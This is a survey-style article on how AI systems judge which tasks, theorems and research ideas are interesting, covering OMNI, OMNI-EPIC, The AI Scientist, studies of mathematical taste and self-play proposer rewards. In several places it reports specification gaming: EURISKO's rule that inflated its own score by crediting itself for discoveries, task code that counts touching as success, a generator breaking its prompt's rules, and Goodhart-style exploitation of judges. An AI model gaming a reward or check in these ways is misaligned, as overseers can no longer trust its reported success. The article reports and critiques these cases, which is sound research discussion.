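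OMNI may have won the kitchen experiment mainly because its tasks were easier, and the experiment can't separate that from the effect of choosing interesting ones. The win looks like the most impressive result because the tasks were unlimited and GPT-4 invented them. GPT-4 had instructions to suggest tasks that were neither too hard nor too easy. If the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but not pick anything up, for example, GPT-4 would suggest picking up the knife, slicing the potato and finding the coffee machine, and would write the code that checked for success. The two competing methods drew their tasks from a random generator that could chain up to ten conditions. One generated task combined breaking an egg with moving a potato to the sink and slicing bread.

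All these results measure how many tasks an agent learns, which is better evidence that the model picks tasks that teach well than that it picks tasks people find interesting. A direct test would compare the model's choices with people's. *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025) compared GPT-4o's judgments of images with people's, then used image pairs labelled by GPT-4o to train another model to predict interestingness. A search guided by that second model would rely on its approximation of GPT-4o's judgments, which themselves only approximate people's.

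### OMNI-EPIC, where the model also writes the world

A flaw in the judge does limited damage when the list of tasks is fixed, because the system can't produce new tasks that exploit it. Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to develop faults once a system optimises against it, for instance if someone trained a task generator to produce tasks the model rates as interesting. They suggest correcting the judge with human ratings as often as necessary.

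Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, took a step towards that harder case by removing the list. Their system keeps an archive of tasks that a simulated robot has learned or failed to learn. In each round, it works as follows:

1. A language model sees up to five learned and five failed tasks, all similar to one picked at random from the archive, and describes a new task in words.
2. A model turns the description into a program that defines the simulated world, the reward and the test for success. If the program doesn't run, the model gets up to five attempts to repair it.
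3. Another model compares the new task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and answers yes or no to whether it is interesting. The system discards the task if the answer is no.
4. The robot trains on the task, starting from what it learned on the most similar task it has already solved. If it fails, a model may revise the task. The result then enters the archive.

Training is slow, so for a run of 200 rounds Faldor and colleagues counted every attempt by the robot as a success. The program started from three simple descriptions and went on to produce ball games with moving targets, deliveries, obstacle courses, a search for a missing person in a two-storey building, and the clearing of a construction site. These tasks are varied, and most would suit a video game, one of the sources of inspiration recommended in the prompt.

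Faldor and colleagues tested whether the judgement of interest mattered by deleting the request for interesting tasks from the prompt and skipping the yes-or-no check. In the long runs, both this version and one without an archive produced a significantly less varied set of tasks than the full system, though each method had only three runs. In shorter runs with real training, the differences in variety were not always significant.

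The second measure counts tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard, that the robot eventually solves, and that a language model rates as interesting given the tasks already solved. OMNI-EPIC scored significantly higher than both reduced versions over five runs each. The interest condition favours OMNI-EPIC, because a model had already filtered its tasks for interest, and every task it learned met the condition. But OMNI-EPIC also scored higher on an older version of the measure without that condition, so agreement between models doesn't fully explain its advantage.

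The yes-or-no check probably contributed little. In the run that Faldor and colleagues describe in most detail, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the judge rejected only one. Most of the effect may have come from the first prompt, which asked for interesting tasks. Other parts of that prompt also made a large difference. The robot learned 5 tasks when the generator was given random past tasks instead of similar ones, and 7 when the generator was given no failed tasks. It learned none when the prompt didn't mention learnability, but that prompt also asked for rich environments with many objects, which may have made the tasks harder. Faldor and colleagues show only one run of each version.

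Fifty people watched videos of the robot and judged whether it had completed its task, but not whether the task was interesting. Their judgments matched the program's own test 72.7% of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from programs that don't match their descriptions. One task description requires the robot to dodge balls for 60 seconds, but the code counts 16 seconds as success. In another task, the code gives the reward for jumping onto a wall as soon as the robot touches it. A language model that judges interest from the description may therefore approve a task that differs from the one the robot learns.

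### Steering by editing the prompt

To correct a learned descriptor, a household would have to compare more recordings. With OMNI, it could instead add to the prompt that one person uses a wheelchair, and the language model could use this information the next time it sorted the tasks.

Zhang and colleagues had to make a similar correction in a third Crafter experiment. They gave every verb five synonyms, so that collecting wood and gathering wood became separate tasks with the same test for success. GPT-3 marked the synonyms as dull, as most people would. But the agent knew no English and had to learn each verb separately, so the researchers counted the synonyms as interesting for it. With OMNI, the agent learned 307 tasks, hardly more than the 302 it learned with learning progress alone and far fewer than the 389 it learned with the oracle. When the researchers added to the prompt that the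 agent did not understand synonyms, it learned 393 tasks with OMNI.

*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* objects that what teaches a person may not teach a machine, and this is a small, real case of that. The problem was easy to fix, but the researchers had an oracle whose better results showed that something was wrong. A robot in a real kitchen has no oracle, and it may neglect something useful without showing any sign of it. Zhang and colleagues report early signs that the models could find such mistakes themselves. When GPT-3 and GPT-4 were shown that the agent's success rates differed between synonyms, they changed their answers without being told why.

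The OMNI-EPIC prompts contain more explicit preferences. They list several ways a task can be interesting, including "Useful according to humans, making it worth learning". A task needs to meet only one of them, so being novel or fun to watch is enough. A fork pattern that nobody has seen before could qualify without being useful to anyone. The generator's prompt also includes an instruction that designs "pose no harm to humans", but the prompt for the judge that filters the tasks does not.

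The generator also doesn't always follow its instructions. The prompt states that the robot cannot pick up or carry objects and forbids tasks that require it. Yet the construction-site task, which Faldor and colleagues present as an example of the system's creativity, requires the robot to pick up bricks, metal and planks and carry them to bins. The model's code for this task counts a brick as picked up when the robot touches it. The model that judges interestingness accepted the task, as might be expected, because its prompt doesn't repeat the rule. Stating a preference in a prompt takes much less work than making thousands of comparisons, but somebody still has to check whether the system has followed it.

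### An image model as the observer of artificial life

A model can judge what is interesting without answering in words. Researchers in artificial life have mostly found interesting simulations by adjusting the rules and watching what happens. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu et al., 2024) replaces the person watching with CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from the internet. CLIP converts an image or text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar embeddings to an image and a caption that fits it.

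A researcher can steer this search by describing in text what should appear. The program then looks for a simulation whose images match the description. When the researchers asked for "one cell" and then "two cells", the program found rules under which a cell copies itself. A search for a caterpillar in simulations of coloured particles succeeded only with at least 1,000 particles.

A second search has no target and looks for simulations that keep changing. If $z_T$ is the embedding of the image at time $T$, the program looks for the simulation with the lowest value of

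$$\mathbb{E}_T\Big[\max_{T'<T}\ \langle z_T, z_{T'}\rangle\Big].$$

The expression inside the brackets is the similarity between the current image and the most similar earlier one, and the program averages this over time. Suppose a simulation produces three images. If the second has a similarity of 0.95 to the first, and the third has a similarity of 0.97 to its closest predecessor, the score is 0.96. A simulation that changes more, with similarities of 0.70 and 0.80, scores 0.75 and ranks higher. This is novelty search within the history of one simulation, with CLIP's embedding as the behaviour descriptor. Kumar and colleagues write that the formula leaves the subjective part to the embedding, which "embodies the observer". The formula has no counterpart to the learnability condition in Hughes and colleagues' definition.

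They applied the formula to relatives of Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its eight neighbours are alive. A rule specifies what happens to a living cell and to a dead one for each count from 0 to 8. That makes 18 yes-or-no choices, or $2^{18}=262{,}144$ possible rules, few enough for a computer to score them all. The Game of Life, which has fascinated people since 1970, scored in the top 5%. This is encouraging but not very precise, because the top 5% contains about 13,000 rules.

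In a third search, the program collected simulations that looked as different from one another as possible. Kumar and colleagues repeated this search using DINOv2, a model trained on images without captions, and then raw pixels in place of CLIP. They found that CLIP's collection was slightly better than DINOv2's at showing the kinds of difference people notice, and that both were much better than the one based on pixels. They compared the collections by eye, so the result again depended on the researchers' own taste.

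A search that rewards high scores from an image model could produce nonsense, as happened with the ImageNet classifier and its orange and blue starfish. Simple rules probably make this less likely, because a simulation can't set each pixel separately. Kumar and colleagues left their most flexible type of simulation, in which a neural network sets the rules, out of the open-ended search. They suspected it would change constantly without producing any meaningful structure.

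### Research agents that score their own ideas

The language model in OMNI-EPIC judges tasks for a robot, but a language model can also judge its own research proposals. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that takes a small working machine-learning program, proposes research ideas based on it, runs the experiments and writes a paper. The model scores each of its own ideas for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. The ideas go into an archive, which the model sees when it proposes the next one.

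The system later tests two of these scores against something outside the model. It checks novelty by searching the scientific literature and discarding ideas that are too similar to published work, and it checks feasibility by running the experiments. It has no such test for interestingness. The closest thing is an automated reviewer, another language model that follows a conference's guidelines and whose scores can go back into the archive to guide later ideas.

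Lu and colleagues report that the best version of the reviewer they tried was about as accurate as human reviewers on past conference papers, but it accepted 31% of the papers the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without an adjusted threshold, accepted 95% of the rejected papers. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports the same weakness in its title.

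Sakana AI, the company that led the work, has since submitted unedited papers by a later version of the system to a workshop with blind human review. One received an average score of 6.33, above the average threshold for acceptance. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system in *Nature*. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) includes a less favourable review, in which the reviewer called the research question interesting and important but gave the paper 3 out of 10 because the results did not support its conclusions. A model may therefore be able to choose a question that appeals to people without being able to produce anything worth reading about it, and a single score would not distinguish these two abilities.

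Researchers are starting to assess such ideas from outside the systems that generate them. *AlphaIdeaBench* (2026) scores the ideas of eight research agents on 12 dimensions. In one example, about AI in scientific discovery, the first version of The AI Scientist averaged 3.75 for novelty, close to the 4 of the most consistently novel system. The second version scored lowest of the eight for technical feasibility. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that researchers should judge these systems more strictly, by new discoveries and independent evidence, and report scientific significance separately from novelty and correctness.

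How well the models judge will matter more if people take part less often. In UBC Computer Science's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), Clune looks forward to communities of AI agents whose discoveries build on one another endlessly. Each agent would start from an archive that earlier agents had filled. If the judges in such a community seldom reject anything, the archive will mostly reflect what the models tend to propose, regardless of how the prompt describes human interest.

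## Mathematics, where model judgements can be checked against experts

OMNI assumes that language models have absorbed what people find interesting. Mathematics is a good subject for testing this because mathematicians leave a long record of the results they care about, in introductions, textbooks and lists of famous theorems. Researchers can compare a model's choices with that record. Some of the oldest programs with a criterion for what is interesting also worked on mathematics.

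### From hand-written rules to evolved ones

Douglas Lenat's program AM, the subject of his 1976 thesis at Stanford, began with simple ideas about sets and proposed concepts such as prime numbers. Lenat wrote the rules that determined which concepts counted as interesting. His next program, EURISKO, could also invent rules, and scored each one for its worth. One new rule quickly reached almost the top score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable discovery. Lenat had to watch the rule run to find this out.

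Other early systems also used hand-written rules, often hundreds of them, which made them hard to extend to new subjects, as Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Matter of Interest*. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, by Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), describes a program that evolves formulas for interestingness and keeps those that lead to the rediscovery of statements people had already written. People no longer have to write the formulas, but existing human mathematics still determines which ones are kept. A formula that is good at leading a program back to known arithmetic may be poor at finding anything new.

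### Models agree with the average person

Mishra and colleagues compared models' judgements of mathematics problems with people's. They used a crowdsourcing website to recruit 63 people with some college mathematics and gave each of them ten problems, mostly taken or adapted from American school contests. Participants had to think about each problem for at least a minute before rating how interesting and how difficult it was, from 0 to 100. Twelve language models rated the same problems, 20 times each. A second group, 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, rated past olympiad problems and gave their reasons.

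For each problem, the researchers averaged the people's ratings and each model's ratings, then calculated R², the squared correlation between the two sets of averages. R² is 1 when the averages fall exactly on a sloping straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The models scored between about 0.48 and 0.78. When the researchers split the people at random into two halves, the R² between the halves was 0.72, so the best models, from the French company Mistral, agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The comparison favours the models, because they were compared with the average of all the people, which is less noisy than an average of half of them. A score above 0.72 therefore doesn't show that a model judges human taste better than people do. With only 18 problems, the human figure is also uncertain (its 95% interval runs from 0.53 to 0.87).

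A model can match people's average rating without matching how much they disagree. Suppose three people rate a problem 20, 50 and 80, and a model answers 50 three times. The averages match, but turning the model's answers into the people's would mean moving two of them by 30 points, an average of 20 points per answer. This average is called the Wasserstein distance. The two halves of the human sample were 9.5 points apart. Eleven of the 12 models were between 15.6 and 21.9 points from the people, with OpenAI's o3 furthest away. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, was closest at 12.4, but the researchers had used a high setting for randomness. At a lower setting, its distance rose to 19.0, so some of its spread was probably random variation rather than knowledge of how people differ.

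Mixing answers from different models worked better. Mishra and colleagues tried all 4,083 possible groups of two or more of the 12 models. The best group, o3 with three Mistral models, was 9.1 points from the people. The best of so many groups might have won by luck, so the researchers also chose a group using some of the problems and tested it on the rest. The distance was still 9.1. Pooling helps only if the models differ; the pair of o3 and GPT-5, for example, was still 20.6 points away. A household robot could use a good pool to predict that its owners will disagree about a task, but not which owner holds which view.

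People distinguished interest from difficulty more than the reasoning models did. The R² between interest and difficulty ratings was 0.47 for the average participant and between 0.90 and 0.96 for the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Some of this gap may be noise, because each person rated a problem once and each model rated it many times. But if a judge's interest ratings nearly match its difficulty ratings, they add little to a system that already filters tasks by difficulty. A robot using such a judge could keep arranging forks in more and more intricate patterns.

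The olympiad contestants' most common reasons for finding a problem interesting were that its statement was simple and elegant, that its solution needed no sophisticated techniques, and that its solution was elegant. These reasons have little to do with difficulty. Mishra and colleagues also asked how important each of 11 such criteria is in general. The contestants' answers ranged from "not important" to "very important" for every criterion. Most models, asked 50 times, gave only one or two different answers per criterion, and only two Mistral models gave answers spread like the contestants'.

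All these ratings concern problems that people wrote, whereas an open-ended system needs a judge for tasks that a model wrote. In a smaller study by Mishra and colleagues, three models wrote 90 contest problems, the researchers removed the invalid ones, and 30 new participants rated part of the collection. The participants found the problems fairly interesting, with averages of about 59 to 63 for the three models. Model judges predicted these ratings much less well than the ratings of human-written problems. The best judge's correlation with people was 0.34 (R² of about 0.11), which was not statistically significant. A model's success with human-written problems also didn't predict its success with these. One reason for the weaker results may be that the new problems were more alike in quality, which leaves less to predict, whereas the first set included a question as dull as "What is 28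 + 13?" OMNI-EPIC uses its judge on model-written tasks, and good agreement on human-written problems doesn't show that the judge works for those.

### What mathematicians single out

People on a crowdsourcing site are not experts, and their taste can be odd. Their second favourite in one batch of model-written problems was a routine exercise in solving two pairs of equations and finding a remainder. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Silvère Gangloff of the University of Ostrava studied mathematicians instead, using choices they had already made rather than asking them.

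Most of the evidence comes from Mathlib, a library of mathematics written for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Gangloff used 237,115 of its theorems, along with the choices of three groups of people who single some theorems out. Contributors to the library mark 3,205 theorems as main results in the documentation of its files. Curators keep four lists, including one of 100 famous theorems and one of the topics in an undergraduate course. The wider community has given names to 1,684 theorems, such as Fermat's little theorem.

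Gangloff then measured features of each theorem that a program can calculate as soon as someone has proved it. Some describe the statement, such as its length and how much it differs from earlier ones. Others describe the proof, such as its size, the longest chain of earlier results beneath it, and how many subjects it draws on. This last feature is an entropy. It is 0 if everything the proof uses comes from algebra, and 1 bit if half comes from algebra and half from topology. The predicted interest of theorem $x$ to group $c$ is a weighted sum,

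$$I_c(x)=\sum_k w_{c,k}\,\varphi_k(x),$$

where $\varphi_k(x)$ is the theorem's percentile on feature $k$ within its own subfield, and the weight $w_{c,k}$ is how much the group seems to care about that feature. Gangloff estimated the weights on some files and tested them on others.

The test score is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Pick one theorem that the group singled out and one that it didn't. The AUROC is the probability that the first has the higher score, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two singled-out theorems score 9 and 4, and three others score 7, 3 and 1. Of the six possible pairs, the singled-out theorem wins all but one (4 against 7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The results for Mathlib were:

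| Score used to rank theorems | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Longest chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Later use in other proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All features known at the time of proof | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Model judge, shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
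| Features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

No single feature did as well as the whole set. Some systems that search for theorems rely on the first row, the length of the proof relative to the statement. But Gangloff points out that a short statement may take a lot of routine calculation to prove, whereas Euclid proved in a few lines that there are infinitely many primes. Later use added nothing to the other features, which helps an exploring system because it has to judge a theorem before anyone has used it.

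The judge in the table is Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024. It rated each statement, with the theorem's name hidden, from 0 for a routine lemma to 9 for a famous landmark. When it was also given the proofs, for a subset of about 24,000 theorems, it did as well as the features on main results and named theorems and better on the curated lists. Gangloff attributes this to the model's knowledge of the canon, the results that courses and surveys cover, which can't be calculated from a single proof. The comparison favours the features in one respect, because Gangloff fitted their weights to each group's choices, while the judge had no such training. Combining the features and the judge gave the highest score for all three groups, so each captures something the other misses.

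The features are so useful because the proofs are formal. Gangloff also studied 20,144 ordinary research papers, which leave much of what a proof relies on unstated, and counted a result as singled out if it was stated in the introduction. On these papers the judge scored 0.669, features of the proof 0.626, and features of the statement 0.529, barely better than guessing. The judge's score did not depend on having the papers in its training data, since it scored slightly higher on 1,418 papers that appeared after its release.

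An AUROC of 0.8 is of limited use for choosing theorems because main results are rare. Contributors marked only about one Mathlib theorem in 74 as a main result. Even with features and judge combined, the average main result ranks below about 19% of the ordinary theorems in its subfield, which is over 1,800 theorems if the subfield has 10,000. A system that kept only the highest scorers would probably keep many theorems that nobody had marked as main results. The theorems scored so far were also written by people for their own reasons. Nobody has yet trained a system to produce theorems that score highly, which is when Goodhart's law would start to matter.

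### Shared taste and individual taste

To find out how much taste the three groups have in common, Gangloff fitted one set of weights $w_0$ for all of them, plus a small correction for each. A group's share is the fraction of its above-chance signal that survives when the common weights replace its own:

$$s_c=\frac{\text{AUROC}_c(w_0)-\frac12}{\text{AUROC}_c(w_c)-\frac12}.$$

For main results, the common weights give an AUROC of 0.758 and the group's own weights give 0.783. Chance is 0.5, so the common weights achieve 0.258/0.283, or 91%, of the improvement over chance that the group's own weights achieve. The share is 99% for the curated lists and 98% for named theorems.

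The common weights favour theorems whose proofs are long relative to their statements and build on a deep chain of results from several subfields. They also favour theorems that differ from earlier ones, but they penalise a theorem if a general language model assigns its wording a low probability. This penalty counts against using surprise as a measure of interest.

Gangloff gave each subfield its own weights, and these predicted choices no better than weights pooled over all subfields, both in Mathlib and across about 30 categories of research papers. This gives no evidence that algebraists and probabilists, for example, value different things. Individual authors do have their own tastes. Corrections estimated from two halves of one author's papers agreed four to six times more closely than corrections from random sets of papers in the same category, though the corrections were small.

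The 91 to 99% share covers only what the features can predict, so it can be high even though the groups chose almost entirely different theorems. Of all the theorems that are either main results or on a curated list, only 3% are both, and the overlap between lists and names is only 10%. If a curator picks a theorem for the story behind it, and no feature records the story, that choice lowers the share's numerator and denominator alike. The groups therefore agree closely about which measurable properties count in a theorem's favour, but they might still disagree about most particular theorems.

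Gangloff also tried Mathlib's common weights on Metamath and HOL Light, two libraries built by other communities. In Metamath, the weights predicted which theorems are on the list of 100 famous theorems almost as well as weights fitted to Metamath itself (0.769 against 0.778). They predicted the same list less well in HOL Light. In Metamath, they also ranked results with names that don't refer to a person, mostly elementary laws such as the commutative law, below ordinary results (0.416). This is because the weights reward long proofs and deep chains, and don't measure how much else is built on a result.

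### Close variants and new definitions

Open-ended systems often make small changes to what they already have, so they constantly have to choose between near-copies. Gangloff took 1,467 results that mathematicians had singled out and had a language model write duller versions of each, such as special cases and weaker statements. With the most trivial versions removed, the features ranked the original first in 62% of cases, compared with 45% for the model judge and 26% for guessing.

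Most of that success came from features that measured how well a statement followed from the text before it in its file. A real explorer would not have this clue, because whoever wrote the file was leading up to the original statement. Without those features the success rate fell to 33%, compared with 21% for guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared on kinds of variant that Gangloff had left out of the training. The features can be used to distinguish an important theorem from an ordinary lemma, but not to decide which of several versions is worth keeping. The judge did better than guessing, but it still chose a duller version more than half the time.

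New definitions were even harder to judge. Mathlib's contributors list 2,735 of its 43,306 definitions as main ones. At predicting which definitions were listed, features of the definition scored 0.609, the judge scored 0.549, and the weights learned from theorems scored 0.522. Later use was the best predictor, at 0.677, but a system can't know a definition's later use when it proposes it. A definition gets its value from the theorems it makes possible, whereas a theorem's content is visible once someone has proved it. So the models and features are weakest at inventing concepts, which is the work AM did. Gangloff suggests keeping new definitions provisionally and judging them by their use. Picbreeder similarly kept the crescents and doughnuts that later led to a skull, but an archive that keeps everything provisionally fills up with definitions that nobody uses.

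### Does being singled out mean being interesting?

Gangloff's method depends on the assumption that the more interesting a group finds a theorem, the more likely the group is to single it out. If $y_c(x)$ is 1 when group $c$ singles out theorem $x$, then

$$\Pr[y_c(x)=1]=F_c(I_c(x))$$

for some increasing function $F_c$. Gangloff gives several cases where this fails. A famous author's theorem gets more citations than an equally interesting one by somebody unknown. A name goes to whoever proved a result first, even if a later version is better. A course may include a theorem because it is easy to teach, and many papers cite a dull technical lemma because they need it. Meanwhile, an interesting result in a little-read paper may go unnoticed.

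Gangloff replies that these distortions affect different groups. For example, an author's fame influences citations and names, but probably not which theorems a contributor marks as the main results of a file. A preference that appears in all the groups is therefore unlikely to come from any one distortion. This is a good defence of general patterns such as the preference for deep proofs.

Gangloff counts fashion as part of interest because mathematicians value a subject's theorems more when the subject becomes fashionable. That may describe mathematicians accurately, but a system that chose its work by these weights would put more effort into already popular subjects, and its output would then make them look even more important.

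Many people's interests are also missing from the record. Mathlib covers mostly undergraduate and classical graduate mathematics, the papers are mostly in pure mathematics, and scientists who use mathematics are left out. A physicist may value a theorem for what it lets her calculate, even if its proof is short. The record also doesn't include people's reasons for their choices. Surveys can collect reasons, but Gangloff objects that they use small samples and capture answers to a question that the researcher chose. The study by Mishra and colleagues has these weaknesses, but it found that models can match people's average ratings while giving different reasons, which a record of choices could not have shown.

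### Ideas that nobody has tried yet

A theorem in a library already has a proof, but researchers must choose what to work on before they know how it will turn out. Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs*, asked experts to judge ideas at this earlier stage. Their system used data from 58 million papers and a language model to write research ideas for particular scientists. More than 100 research group leaders, in fields from the natural sciences to the humanities, rated over 4,400 ideas written for them. Gu and Krenn then trained a neural network on the ratings to predict which ideas a scientist will like, and also had a language model rank the ideas without seeing any ratings. The design suits the question because each judge knew the field and could say whether the idea appealed to them personally.

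But an expert's interest in an untested idea may not last. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited over 100 researchers in language processing to write ideas and review others blind. The reviewers rated a model's ideas as more novel than the experts' ideas and slightly less feasible. In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out ideas assigned to them at random. After reviewers saw the finished projects, their scores fell much further for the model's ideas than for the experts' ideas. A system that learned from first impressions would learn to write attractive proposals, some of which would disappoint when carried out.

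### Who sets the agenda

Which problems deserve effort became a public dispute in 2026. In September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that a model the company had begun training on 28 August had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem, and more than 100 other long-standing problems across most areas of mathematics.

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, responded to such results with a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) reports that it came a week after AI solved one of the biggest open problems in the field. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they object to AI companies using these problems as a benchmark, because solving them is "only a tool and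 proxy" for understanding. Famous problems were once landmarks because a solution was a sure sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then spent years discussing, simplifying and turning into textbooks. Supervisors also choose problems for students partly for the skills the students will gain.

This is an argument from Goodhart's law. Solving a famous problem was a good measure of understanding as long as people had to understand something new to solve it. If a company makes solutions the target and announces them in a rush, they are no longer a good measure of understanding. The medallists fear that mass-producing true-or-false answers could "destroy fertile ground" for new ideas.

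The declaration followed the earlier Leiden Declaration. Harris (2026), one of the Leiden authors, writes in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that industry publicity promotes a distorted image of what mathematics is for. The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) reports that the Leiden authors also worry that researchers will crowd into problems that suit the new tools and neglect others. Human research would then narrow in the way that open-ended systems do.

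TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that, for its next release, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting papers into 372 groups. The problems were open, so people had already decided that these questions were worth asking, and OpenAI then decided which of them its model would use computing time on. A list of open problems also leaves out the part of mathematics that consists of finding a new question or a good definition.

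OpenAI has taken advice on other parts of the process. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which announced the release on 6 October, the company says it consulted an independent group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study about how to share results. Later that month, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. In doing so, OpenAI accepted much of the medallists' distinction between a solution and understanding. The mathematicians who join these groups will be working to understand answers to questions that OpenAI selected.

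Not every mathematician agrees that understanding comes first. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, shares many of the medallists' concerns but describes a spectrum from people who value understanding as a means to solving problems to people who value problems as a means to understanding. He says the letter could be read as calling the temperament of some mathematicians, including himself, wrong. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, also didn't sign. He most loves solving hard problems and being first to do it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026).

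In an essay from 2000, Gowers contrasted the problem-solving culture of combinatorics with the theory-building culture of other areas. Gangloff cites that contrast as a reason to expect subfields to have different tastes. Gangloff's data showed no such difference, but a problem-solver and a theory-builder may well single out the same theorem, one because it was hard and the other because it explained something. They would disagree about what to work on next, which data on finished theorems can't show.

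In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. He says that mathematicians already use theorems they don't fully understand, and that a large number of machine proofs may force them to decide what is worth understanding. That is plausible, but it assumes that mathematicians will have the time and the students to do it, which the medallists doubt.

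In the other reply, M. Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU in Munich, finds it unsurprising that companies and mathematicians have different goals. He blames the profession's reward system, in which departments count papers and journals compete for results, and thinks the medallists missed a chance to call for its reform. His criticism also applies to any judge trained on what mathematicians single out as interesting. Authors write introductions partly to get their papers published, so a model trained on introductions will learn what journals reward as well as what mathematicians find interesting.

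## Self-play training, where a model writes its own problems

OpenAI gave its model problems that people had already posed, but in self-play training a language model writes the problems as well as solving them. A proposer (called a challenger or a conjecturer in some papers) writes each problem, and a solver attempts it. Training rewards the solver for correct answers and the proposer for good problems, so the criterion for what is interesting changes the proposer itself instead of just selecting among its problems. A language model also wrote the tasks in OMNI-EPIC, but nobody trained it to score well, whereas a proposer keeps getting better at scoring well even if its problems aren't useful.

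### Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used one language model as both proposer and solver, with no human-written problems to train on. The tasks involve short Python programs. Suppose the proposer writes a program that returns the largest number in a list, and supplies the list 3, 9, 4. A code executor, which is ordinary software for running programs, produces the output 9. The solver may then have to predict the output from the program and the list, or find a list that makes the program return 9. In another type of task, it gets several inputs and outputs with a short hint and has to write the program. The executor can check every answer, so no person has to mark them.

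The executor also filters which proposed tasks enter training. It runs each program twice and rejects any that crashes, gives two different outputs or uses a forbidden package. Valid tasks go into an archive. Each time the proposer writes a program, it receives six earlier tasks from the archive and an instruction to make something different. The archive began with a single program that returned its input unchanged.

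To set the proposer's reward, the solver attempts each task eight times. If $s$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1,\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

One success in eight attempts earns the proposer 1 − 1/8 = 0.875, four successes earn 0.5, and eight earn nothing. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to the hardest task the solver can manage at all, although Zhao and colleagues write that "tasks of moderate difficulty" earn the most. The learnability measure $p(1-p)$, by contrast, is highest at four successes.

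Chance narrows the gap between the text and the formula, because a very hard task often produces no success in eight attempts and then earns nothing. If the solver's true chance of success is $p$, the proposer's average reward is

$$1-(1-p)^8-p.$$

The proposer's expected reward is 0.53 when the solver's success rate $p$ is 1/8 and 0.50 when $p$ is 1/2. It peaks at 0.65 when $p$ is about 0.26, so the proposer does best with tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. More attempts per task would favour harder tasks. With 100 attempts, the proposer would do best with tasks that the solver gets right less than 5% of the time.

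### R-Zero replaces the executor with a vote

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, trained two copies of one model, a proposer and a solver, on questions that no executor can check. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer counts as correct. If $q$ is the share of attempts that give this answer, the proposer's reward, as *Learning What to Practice* (2026) restates it, is

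$$r=1-2\left|q-\tfrac12\right|.$$

The reward is highest when half of the solver's answers agree. Suppose the solver makes eight attempts under each system:

| Solver's eight answers | Absolute Zero's reward | R-Zero's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 8 correct | 0 | 0 |
| 4 correct, 4 different wrong ones | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 correct, 7 different wrong ones | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| None correct, 4 of them the same | 0 | 1 |

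R-Zero favours moderately difficult questions, but it judges difficulty by how often the solver's answers match each other, not by how often they are correct. In the last row, the proposer earns full marks for a question that the solver never answers correctly, and the solver then trains on a wrong answer. Solvers also train on wrong answers in practice. According to VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling*, 79% of the answers chosen by majority vote were correct in the first round of training, and the share fell as the questions got harder.

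R-Zero also penalises the proposer for repeating itself, by grouping questions whose wording overlaps. A programmer chose this measure of difference, as with the behaviour descriptors in novelty search, and a proposer can satisfy it by rewording its questions. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which trains a model to use tools on images, raises a more basic objection to the uncertainty reward. A high reward shows that a question confuses the solver, but not that answering it requires a tool or would make the solver better at using one.

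### How much the proposer's reward contributed

Absolute Zero raised one model with 7 billion parameters, already specialised in code, from 40.2 to 50.4 on an average of coding and mathematics tests, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although its self-play training used only programs. Larger versions of this model gained more, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model from Meta, gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on human-selected mathematics problems.

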